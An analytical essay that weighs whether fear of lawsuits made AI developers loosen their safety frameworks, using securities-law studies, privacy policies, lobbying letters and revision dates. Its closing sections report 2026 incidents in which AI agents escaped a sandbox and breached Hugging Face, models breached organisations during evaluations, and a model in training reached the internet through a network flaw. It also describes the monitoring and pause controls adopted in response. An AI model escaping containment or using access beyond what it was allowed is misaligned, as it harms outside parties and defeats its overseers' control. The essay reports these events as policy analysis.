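AI developers have been revising their safety frameworks for only three years, during which competition, testing methods and statutes also changed. Securities law allows better comparisons, because courts and legislatures have several times made some companies harder to sue without changing the rules for others. Studies of securities law have reached different conclusions about whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies disclose less. Research on privacy policies and court rulings on codes of conduct deal more directly with vague wording, but neither shows that fear of lawsuits caused the vagueness.

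### When Congress protected forecasts

Publicly traded American companies often publish sales or profit forecasts, although the law doesn't require them to. If a company misses its forecast and the share price drops, shareholders may bring a class action, a single suit on behalf of everyone who bought at the higher price. That risk gives managers a reason to keep quiet, but shareholders also sue companies that hid bad news, so managers have a reason to disclose it early.

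*Do the SEC's Safe Harbor Provisions Encourage Forward-Looking Disclosures?* (Skinner, 1995) discusses surveys in which chief executives said they were reluctant to publish forward-looking information because it exposed them to shareholder suits. These surveys are rare direct evidence of what decision-makers were thinking, though executives who wanted legal protection had an obvious reason to answer that way.

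In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over their forecasts. The Act made class actions harder to bring and created a safe harbor for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) compared forecasts by 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies before and after the Act. Significantly more of the companies issued forecasts afterwards, and the average number per company rose. The forecasts were no less accurate than before.

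An earlier version of the study, which Stanford Business School (1998) described in a press release, used 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996 and also found some evidence of narrower ranges, especially among computer and software companies. For example, a company that had predicted profits of $0.80 to $1.20 a share might later have predicted $0.95 to $1.05. The narrower forecast is easier to miss, so a company worried about lawsuits would avoid it. The liability explanation predicts something similar for safety frameworks.

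However, the Act covered the whole country, so the researchers had no unaffected companies for comparison. A booming technology industry might have produced more forecasts in 1996 even without it. Johnson and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that disclosure rose most among the companies at greatest risk of a lawsuit. But staff at the SEC, the federal securities regulator, reported in 1997 that companies had so far been reluctant to provide significantly more forward-looking information.

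### Two natural experiments with opposite results

Later researchers studied legal changes that affected only some companies. *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) examines derivative suits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states passed laws requiring shareholders to ask the board to act before bringing such a suit. Boards usually refuse, because most of their members are often defendants. Earlier research found that the laws cut derivative suits by about a third.

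The applicable law is that of the state where a company is incorporated, which is often not where it operates. Bourveau and colleagues could therefore compare companies with and without the new protection while allowing for local economic conditions and industry trends. Their main sample had 30,873 observations from 1998 to 2007, each covering one company in one year.

Companies that gained the protection published about 29% more earnings forecasts. For a typical company in the sample, which issued fewer than one a year, that meant roughly one extra forecast every four years. Managers' discussion of results in annual reports grew by 6.67%, and voluntary filings rose by 7.76%. Companies published more good and bad news, and their forecasts became more precise. The increase began in the year the law took effect and came mainly from companies that had faced a high risk of derivative suits or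 worked in unpredictable industries.

Reduced fear of lawsuits may explain only part of this increase. Shareholders who can no longer easily sue may demand more information to monitor managers in other ways. The effect on forecasts seemed strongest among companies with many small institutional shareholders, who depend more on lawsuits to discipline managers. To that extent, companies disclosed more because investors asked for it rather than because they were less afraid of being sued.

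Houston, Lin and colleagues, in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found the opposite effect. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruling about the computer company Silicon Graphics made securities suits harder to bring in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states. Shareholders there had to present facts strongly suggesting that a company had been "deliberately reckless", while ordinary recklessness was enough elsewhere. Class actions fell 50% more in the Ninth Circuit than in other circuits.

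The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) describes a study that matched 467 Ninth Circuit companies with 467 similar companies elsewhere and followed both groups from four years before the ruling to four years after. The Ninth Circuit companies became about 6% less likely to issue at least one forecast a year. The two groups had issued about the same number of forecasts before the ruling, but three years after it, the Ninth Circuit companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. That gap is also about 29%, but in the opposite direction from the one in the study of derivative suits.

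Other legal changes support this result. In 2007, the Supreme Court replaced the Ninth Circuit's strict rule with a more uniform standard, and companies in that circuit became more likely to issue forecasts again. Nevada companies forecast less after a 2001 change in the state's corporate law reduced their risk of lawsuits. After a 2010 ruling stopped investors who had bought shares on foreign exchanges from suing in American courts, companies with a larger share of their trading abroad cut their forecasts more, according to a separate study.

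The two sets of results may differ because class actions often punish companies for concealing bad news, so a company with less to fear from them has less reason to warn investors early. Derivative suits cover a wider range of misconduct, such as self-dealing, so making them harder to bring may not weaken that incentive as much. But the type of lawsuit can't be the whole explanation, because Nevada's reform also changed state corporate law, as the derivative-suit laws did, and it reduced forecasts.

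Negligence law may require a developer to warn users about a danger, but it does not generally require a company to announce its future precautions. A company therefore takes less legal risk by staying silent about a pause commitment than by staying silent about falling profits. The threat of class actions, which led companies to disclose more, would do little to protect such a commitment. It could do more to protect Anthropic's Risk Reports, particularly once the company has public shareholders, because those reports resemble early warnings of bad news.

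### Clearer reports and better warnings

The number of forecasts doesn't fully measure vagueness, because a company could publish just as many and make each one harder to understand. Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues (2019), in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures*, found that after the Silicon Graphics ruling, the financial disclosures of Ninth Circuit companies became significantly more readable than those of comparable companies elsewhere. The same fall in legal exposure therefore seems to have produced fewer forecasts but clearer documents. *Bogging Down Investors* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also studies the ruling and describes the risk of securities suits as an underexplored source of unreadable reports.

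This is some of the best evidence that legal exposure affects wording, but a statement's readability doesn't show how much it commits a company to do. "We take security seriously" is easy to read and promises almost nothing, while a precise rule about who may copy model weights could be hard to read.

Legal risk can also make writing clearer. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure: The Use of Meaningful Cautionary Language* (2007) examined the warnings that companies attach to forecasts to qualify for a legal safe harbor. Companies at greater risk of lawsuits included more warnings, updated them more from year to year and made them easier to read. They had a reason to be clear because the safe harbor protects a forecast only if the warnings are meaningful.

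Companies added warnings when their legal risk rose but did not remove them when it fell. If AI developers behave the same way, a law that reduced their liability might not bring back the hard commitments they had dropped, even if they dropped them for fear of lawsuits.

Companies may also respond to legal risk by moving information out of public view. *Why Disclose Privately?* used differences in judges' ideology to identify changes in the risk of shareholder suits, and found that managers gave analysts more private warnings about earnings when the risk rose. The study inferred these warnings from analysts' revised forecasts because nobody could observe the conversations directly. Anthropic also did not publish its precise list of weapons-related abilities, though security is a likelier reason than legal risk.

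### After a company has faced a lawsuit

In *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) compared companies' disclosures before and after 827 class actions over disclosure, all filed between 1996 and 2005. They found consistent evidence that the companies disclosed less after being sued, and no evidence that they responded with more or better information. They concluded that litigation encourages companies to avoid statements they may later be held accountable for.

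A published comment, *Discussion of ‘shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior’* (2009), accepts that the sued companies disclosed less and with less precision but questions whether the lawsuits caused the change. Many companies are sued just after a bad year, and a company in trouble may stop forecasting because it no longer knows what its profits will be. If an AI developer loosened its safety framework after an accident, the cause would be similarly unclear. The developer might be worried about lawsuits, or its engineers might have learned from the accident that the old rules didn't work.

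Managers who conclude that disclosure is dangerous may be right. *The Risks of Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) found that defendants in securities class actions were more likely to do badly if they had disclosed more through press releases and conference calls. *Use of Optimistic Language in Public Disclosure Statements* (The D&O Diary, 2012) reports another group's finding that companies facing such suits had generally used more optimistic language than companies that weren't sued. That group recommended managing the tone of disclosures as a "straightforward means of reducing litigation risk".

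A company that follows this advice might replace "our filters stop dangerous requests" with "our filters may not stop every dangerous request". The second version is weaker but more accurate, since no filter is perfect. Fear of lawsuits can therefore lead companies to remove overconfident claims as well as useful commitments, and a reader can't tell from the edited text alone which they removed.

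### Privacy policies

Privacy policies resemble AI safety frameworks more than earnings forecasts do, because a company uses them to tell the public how it will behave. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can treat a broken privacy promise as deception even if nobody has lost money. In 2014, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by saying their messages would disappear, when recipients had several ways to save them.

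*A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues, 2016) analysed the vague terms in 15 privacy policies. These terms included "may", which leaves open whether a company does something, and "as needed", which leaves open when it does it. In surveys about hypothetical situations, people were less willing to share personal information when the wording was vaguer. Vagueness can therefore reduce trust in a company somewhat, but the study did not test why companies chose those words.

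Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides a partial test of how legal exposure changes corporate promises. Since May 2018, it has allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal et al., 2020) compared 6,278 English-language privacy policies from before and after the regulation took effect. The policies grew considerably longer and covered more data practices. They also became more specific on average, although some companies covered more practices in less specific language.

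If the threat of punishment always produced vague wording, the average policy should have become less specific. But the GDPR also dictates what policies must contain, so the study cannot separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the content rules. Neither study isolates enforcement as a cause of ambiguity. That would require comparing companies that faced the same content rules but different chances of punishment.

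General wording doesn't always protect a company from the FTC. The hotel group Wyndham told customers it used "industry standard practices" to protect their data. After hackers broke into its systems three times, the FTC sued, alleging among other things that Wyndham's security was so poor that the statement was deceptive. A federal judge refused to dismiss that claim in 2014, and the case later settled. An AI developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards is in a similar position, because the phrase is open to interpretation but still implies that some safeguards exist.

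### Codes of conduct that investors cannot sue on

Securities law gives companies a direct reason to use general language. Courts treat some statements as puffery, meaning they are too vague to matter to a reasonable investor, so investors cannot sue over them even if they are false. A company's statement that it values integrity is usually puffery, even if its managers were behaving badly when the company published it.

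*Singh v. Cigna* (2019) is a clear example. The health insurer Cigna had published a code of ethics that stressed integrity and compliance, and had told investors it had policies and procedures for following the rules of Medicare, the federal health programme. In January 2016, regulators suspended it from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans because of serious compliance failures. Its share price fell and investors sued. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of their case. It called the statements in the code a "textbook example" of puffery and found the statements about policies and procedures too generic for investors to rely on.

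The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, took a similar approach in a 2017 case against Hewlett-Packard. The company had promoted its ethics code while its chief executive was allegedly violating it. The court treated the code as aspirational, since it described how employees should behave and did not guarantee that they would. If such a code were a guarantee, almost any violation of it could become a fraud claim.

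A developer selling shares would therefore be safer saying "we are committed to responsible development" than "every model passes a containment test before release". If the company skipped a test, only the second statement would clearly be false. Vague statements to investors also protect the company more than a vague framework would in a negligence suit, because a judge can dismiss a fraud claim based on puffery before the investors get any internal documents.

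Courts do not automatically treat safety claims as puffery. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's safety statements, including its reported accident rate. A federal court in West Virginia let the case proceed in 2012. Investors can check an accident rate against the facts, much as they could check a statement in a Risk Report that a safeguard was working on a particular date.

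These rulings show that general language can protect companies in court, but not that companies choose it for that reason. Codes of ethics have to cover thousands of employees in very different jobs, so lawyers would probably write them broadly even if investors could sue over every line.

### How closely safety frameworks resemble these documents

| Document | Kind of statement | Who usually sues | Over what loss | How often |
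|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings forecast | Prediction | Shareholders | Fall in share price | Regularly: Rogers and Van Buskirk studied 827 disclosure suits from ten years |
| Privacy policy | Description and promise | Regulators, sometimes users | Deception or misuse of data | Occasionally |
| Code of conduct | Mostly aspiration | Shareholders | Fall in share price | Usually after a scandal |
| Safety framework | Promise, prediction and description | Injured people or businesses | Injury or property damage | No known judgment so far |

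Disclosure suits are more frequent than suits over AI safety frameworks, which weakens the comparison with securities law. Managers and their lawyers can learn from an average of more than 80 disclosure suits a year. AI developers have no judgment showing which sentence in a framework led a company to lose a case, so they may not react as strongly. But a cautious lawyer might worry more about a document that no court has yet interpreted.

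A company also has more control over its promises than over its profits. A recession or a new competitor may ruin a forecast however hard the company works, but it can usually keep a promise to run a test on a machine with no internet connection. The forecast studies are therefore a poor guide to simple precautions and a better one to commitments that depend on unsolved research, such as protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Bourveau and colleagues found a significant increase in disclosure in unpredictable industries but not in more predictable ones, which suggests that legal exposure matters more when a company cannot be sure its statements will prove true.

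The effects were also small. A drop of about a third in derivative suits led the typical company to publish one more forecast every four years. Most companies changed how much they disclosed rather than starting or stopping altogether. Effects of that size could plausibly explain a softened verb or a missing number in a safety framework, but they are weak evidence that fear of lawsuits led a company to remove an entire pause commitment.

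## Signs of a legal motive in the record

Studies of other industries show that fear of lawsuits can change what companies publish. The evidence on whether it changed AI safety frameworks comes from how developers worded their policies, what they asked lawmakers for, and when their commitments weakened. Little of this evidence supports the simplest form of the liability explanation, in which a developer loosens its framework so that plaintiffs can't use it in court.

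### Legal language in the frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP contains several phrases that limit what a plaintiff could call a promise, and a lawyer probably wrote or at least approved them. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, and a footnote to its list of planned safeguards asks readers not to treat the list as "any separate or additional plans". Choosing to include an extra model in a Risk Report does not expand the company's commitments. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that a report is complete about anything more recent than its coverage date.

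One passage gives outside reviewers the whole Risk Report, except for what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or "maintain our legal rights". Its example is information that Anthropic might lose the right to treat as confidential by sharing it. Lawyers therefore seem to have influenced at least one clause, but to protect confidentiality. A lawyer worried about negligence suits would have wanted more control over the reviewers, who may publish their concerns about Anthropic's conduct.

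A disclaimer can also let a company say more. In October 2024, Anthropic published detailed "non-binding descriptions" of its future ASL-3 safeguards, which included requiring several people to approve access to the model weights and planting decoy files of fake weights to catch intruders. The "non-binding" label works like the warnings that companies attach to earnings forecasts, but an injured person could still use the list to argue that these precautions were feasible.

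Other parts of the RSP would help a plaintiff. When an employee reports a possible violation, Anthropic promises to investigate, write down its findings and update the board every quarter. If the violation is real and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly. Its non-disparagement agreements cannot stop former employees from raising safety concerns. After an accident, a plaintiff might therefore be able to obtain written findings, show that directors knew about the problem and question former staff who were free to discuss it. The directors' knowledge could also support a claim for punitive damages in California.

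In May 2026, OpenAI adopted a two-document arrangement like Anthropic's. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of California's Senate Bill 53 and the European code of practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach and include practices that the law does not require.

The legal document is vaguer than the Preparedness Framework in only some respects. Its second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the Framework's test for the High threshold, including the comparison with the tools of 2021. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Framework thirteen months earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it.

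The two documents differ more on unreleased models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The legal document's processes apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally, so the firmer promise is in the voluntary document. Like Anthropic's split, this arrangement protects the company more from regulators than from negligence suits.

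### Privileged advice and public filings

No developer has publicly given fear of lawsuits as a reason for weakening its framework. Karnofsky doesn't give it in his account of Anthropic's rewrite, and it isn't among the criteria in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It made long-range autonomy and nuclear risks research topics because they didn't yet meet these criteria. Scientific uncertainty explains the requirement that a risk be measurable better than liability does.

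A company's silence about legal motives is only weak evidence that it had none, because attorney-client privilege lets it keep confidential legal advice out of court. A lawyer might recommend "may" instead of "will" so that nobody could quote the sentence in a lawsuit. That note would normally be privileged, and the company would have no reason to release it. An observer might start by thinking there is a 40% chance that legal fears shaped a revision. If a company with that motive would stay silent 95% of the time, and a company without it always would, silence lowers the estimate only to about 39%.

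Securities filings are a more promising source, since public companies must use them to describe the main risks to their business. A general warning that AI products may lead to lawsuits would be weak evidence, because companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have many reasons to give one, and it would show only that management foresaw legal exposure. A statement that a company's own safety commitments could increase its liability would be much closer to direct evidence, especially if the company then revised those commitments.

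Anthropic disclosed in its November 2026 filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for automated research, which a defence lawyer might have preferred to leave out. Securities law may have encouraged the disclosure, since it punishes companies that hide important facts from investors. OpenAI relied on its safety scorecard in *Raine*, which suggests that its lawyers, too, consider some safety documents useful.

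### What Anthropic asked of California

Developers' lobbying shows more clearly what they want from tort law. In 2024, California's legislature considered Senate Bill 1047, which would have required a written safety and security protocol, much like a safety framework, from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. The July version of the bill would have let the state sue a developer over an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been hurt.

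In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. The company did not want the state to enforce the contents of protocols before harm occurred. After a catastrophe, it wanted the quality of a developer's protocol to count in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Under this proposal, if the protocol fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the disaster, the developer would share liability even if a criminal had misused the model.

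Anthropic described the protocols as a record of "companies' beliefs about what constitutes a reasonable standard of care". In *Wright*, Wal-Mart won a new trial because a judge had invited jurors to read its manual in much the same way. Anthropic volunteered this reading of its own industry's protocols ten months after publishing its first RSP, which is hard to reconcile with a simple wish to keep safety frameworks out of court.

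By August 21, legislators had accepted many of Anthropic's amendments, and Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It listed as one benefit that the bill tied developers' liability to the quality of their protocols. It also complained that some companies had been vague about their safety policies. Anthropic argued that a company facing only public disapproval could adopt very weak practices, and suggested stronger liability for catastrophes as one possible remedy. On this view, developers write weak frameworks because they face too little legal risk.

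The proposal also had advantages for Anthropic. It would have replaced supervision before an accident with liability afterward, and only for disasters that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Anthropic already had a detailed framework, so a comparison of protocols might have hurt its rivals more. But a developer couldn't have escaped the rule by writing vaguely, because a court could have treated a vague protocol as a poor one. In the earlier calculation, this would have made vague wording the more expensive choice.

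The July letter contains evidence that legal enforcement makes a developer want looser wording. Anthropic asked legislators not to expect completely precise and reproducible test procedures. It called safety protocols "wet clay" and said that using the RSP for its first product launch had exposed many ambiguities. It also argued that a developer couldn't describe every test in full before a training run that might last months. Anthropic was objecting to enforcement by the state, though, and seemed comfortable with courts judging the same documents after a catastrophe.

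Twelve weeks later, Anthropic published version 2.0 of the RSP, which replaced exact testing figures with judgements. Newsom had vetoed the bill about two weeks earlier, so the company was not complying with a new law, though its staff probably drafted the revision during the debate. Anthropic said it had learned from its first year under the policy that it needed "more flexibility". The letter and the revision are consistent if the company thought its rules were too immature to enforce word by word but good enough for a court to judge as a whole.

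OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter sent on the same day as Anthropic's letter to Newsom. It wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, partly for national security, and feared that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. OpenAI didn't mention liability or reasonable care in the letter. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill. A company that feared the liability provision might have attacked it, or might have chosen arguments with more public appeal.

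Anthropic's support for enforceable frameworks continued after the veto. KQED reports that it was the first large AI company to endorse Senate Bill 53.

### A liability shield in Illinois

OpenAI's position became clearer in 2026, and then less clear. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have protected developers from liability for accidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. A developer would qualify if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to PPC Land. Munis found no measure in the bill to enforce the safety protocol.

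OpenAI backed the bill, while Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, who advocates strict liability, told Munis that the bill offered near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

A shield like this would lower a developer's exposure, but it might increase the reward for vague wording. Victims could then win compensation only by proving intent or recklessness, and a promise that the company knowingly broke would be some of their best evidence. Suppose the shield cut a developer's chance of losing to 2% if its wording was vague and 1% if it had kept a hard commitment, but only to 20% if it had broken one. With the original example's other figures unchanged, the hard commitment would cost $1.15 million and vague wording $400,000. Both would cost much less than before, but vague wording would now save $750,000, up from $500,000.

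OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer later said in written testimony that the company did not support the safe harbor, had been silent on that provision, and had backed the bill for other reasons, according to a Transformer report reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). In April, however, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Wired that the company supported the bill's approach. The episode suggests that OpenAI saw some value in protection from lawsuits, or at least did not object to it, but it is not evidence of how the company worded its own framework.

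Both companies later endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which would require outside audits of whether developers follow their safety frameworks. An auditor who found a broken promise would help future plaintiffs. A developer trying to hide broken promises from courts would therefore be unlikely to want these audits, although it could still limit the risk by making few promises that an auditor could check.

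### Did the lawsuits come first?

Developers had made most of the changes that weakened their frameworks before the series of suits against OpenAI began with *Raine* in August 2025, although *Garcia* was already in court by early 2025. If lawsuits had caused the weakening, most of it should have followed the first major suits. Anthropic loosened parts of the RSP in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. In February 2025, Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend partly on what rivals did, and in April OpenAI replaced its medium-risk limit and dropped persuasion from its framework.

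Five revisions with notable weakenings came in the 23 months between the first RSP and *Raine*. In the 15 months after *Raine*, there was one large weakening, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, and smaller revisions that loosened some passages and tightened others. Karnofsky started arguing for the rewrite six months before the *Raine* complaint.

This is good evidence that developers were not reacting to those suits, but they could have anticipated them. Anthropic's July 2024 letter discusses tort law and reasonable care in detail, so at least some of its staff knew, before the company made any of these changes, that a court might weigh a safety framework. The letter is the best available support for the third link in the liability explanation, which requires drafters to foresee the exposure. It also fits poorly with the fourth link, since Anthropic's only public response was to ask for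 frameworks to be used that way.

### Which developers weakened most

A comparison between companies gives a similar result. Among the developers whose revisions are well documented, OpenAI faces the most injury suits, but Anthropic, which none of those suits names, made the largest change. The suits against OpenAI include *Raine* and the seven complaints that followed in November 2025. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* links to a newer case over claims that ChatGPT advised an engineer to stop taking seizure medication. Despite these suits, OpenAI still relied on the April 2025 Preparedness Framework when it classified Astra in September 2026.

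Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, while Google was still a defendant in *Garcia*. Companies that faced more lawsuits therefore didn't consistently weaken their commitments more.

This test is very weak because only three developers can be compared over several dated revisions. Even if the two rankings had matched perfectly, a match like that would occur by chance one time in six. The number of suits also depends heavily on how many people use a company's chatbot, and most of the suits concern harms that safety frameworks barely cover. Anthropic's lawyers could have worried about a single catastrophic claim while OpenAI's lawyers dealt with several smaller ones.

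### Commitments after the 2026 incidents

Developers' legal exposure rose sharply in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during evaluations. By the end of September, the FTC had confirmed an inquiry into several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Harm to outside businesses is much closer to what safety frameworks cover than the harms alleged in the chatbot suits are. If the liability explanation is right, commitments should therefore become vaguer from this point on.

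OpenAI instead made some of its most measurable promises. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding a concern. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. For models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, the rule covers all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations that involve tools.

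A plaintiff could easily use such a rule, because breaking it can be linked to an injury more directly than breaking most promises in the older frameworks. Suppose an alert reaches staff at 2:00, nobody has ruled out an attack by 2:30, and the model is still running at 4:00, when it damages a hospital's computers. The records would show that staff broke the rule and that shutting the model down during the last 90 minutes could have prevented the damage.

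OpenAI also published an analysis that could help Hugging Face or anyone else harmed in July. Business Today reports that the company replayed the recorded attack with its new monitoring system in place. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A plaintiff could argue that better monitoring would have given OpenAI more than a day to stop the attack.

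This openness carries less legal risk than it seems to, because courts generally don't treat later precautions as proof of earlier negligence. The plaintiff might still use the new system to show that monitoring was feasible, if OpenAI disputed that. If another accident happened after OpenAI adopted the new rules, this protection would not apply to them.

The next incident came on September 20, when a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. By OpenAI's own figures, the company met its 30-minute target and could cite the promise in its defence, so a hard commitment can help a developer that keeps it.

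In November, OpenAI published further rules requiring models to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. The company has also introduced safety cases. It said "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no live internet access". This is close to the simple precaution that a cautious drafter might have left out, yet OpenAI presented it as a requirement of responsible conduct. IT之家 reports that a new control system can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

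Most of these commitments appear in announcements, which OpenAI can replace more quietly than a formal framework. In August, OpenAI promised a broader approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, saying it "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal reports that the company attributed its changes to its models' growing abilities and the Hugging Face attack. The rewritten framework will be a better test of the liability explanation. If OpenAI leaves out the 30-minute rule but keeps following it, a legal motive will look more likely.

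Other commitments from the same autumn could produce evidence for lawsuits. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Those evaluators could later be called as witnesses. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so the government can't sue a company for ignoring it. But an injured person could offer it as evidence of what the company had agreed was necessary. Ramakrishnan has already argued that voluntary commitments to governments could help establish a duty of care.

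### Predictions and observations

The table compares what each explanation would lead us to expect with what happened. These predictions were reconstructed after the events, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

| Test | Liability | Competition | Scientific uncertainty | Reputation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should courts weigh safety plans? | Developers object | Careful developers agree if rivals face the same rule | Developers agree if plans can stay flexible | No clear prediction | Anthropic proposed it and asked for flexibility; OpenAI's letter did not address it |
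| When does wording weaken? | After lawsuits, or earlier if drafters foresee them | When keeping a promise would mean falling behind | When tests give unclear results | Before a developer publicly breaks a promise | Mostly before August 2025; the pause commitment went in February 2026, as tests became harder to interpret |
| Who weakens most? | The developer with the most exposure to suits | The developer whose promises would slow it down most | The developer with the most detailed but immature tests | The developer with the best-known promises | Anthropic, which had a famous pause commitment and faced none of the chatbot suits described here |
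| What follows a serious incident? | Fewer measurable promises | Few promises that slow development | More monitoring and precaution | Visible new promises | OpenAI set time limits, paused training and published results |
| Do developers want outside audits? | No, because audits produce evidence | Yes, if rivals face them too | Yes, if auditors allow for uncertainty | Yes, if the developer expects to pass | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit bill |
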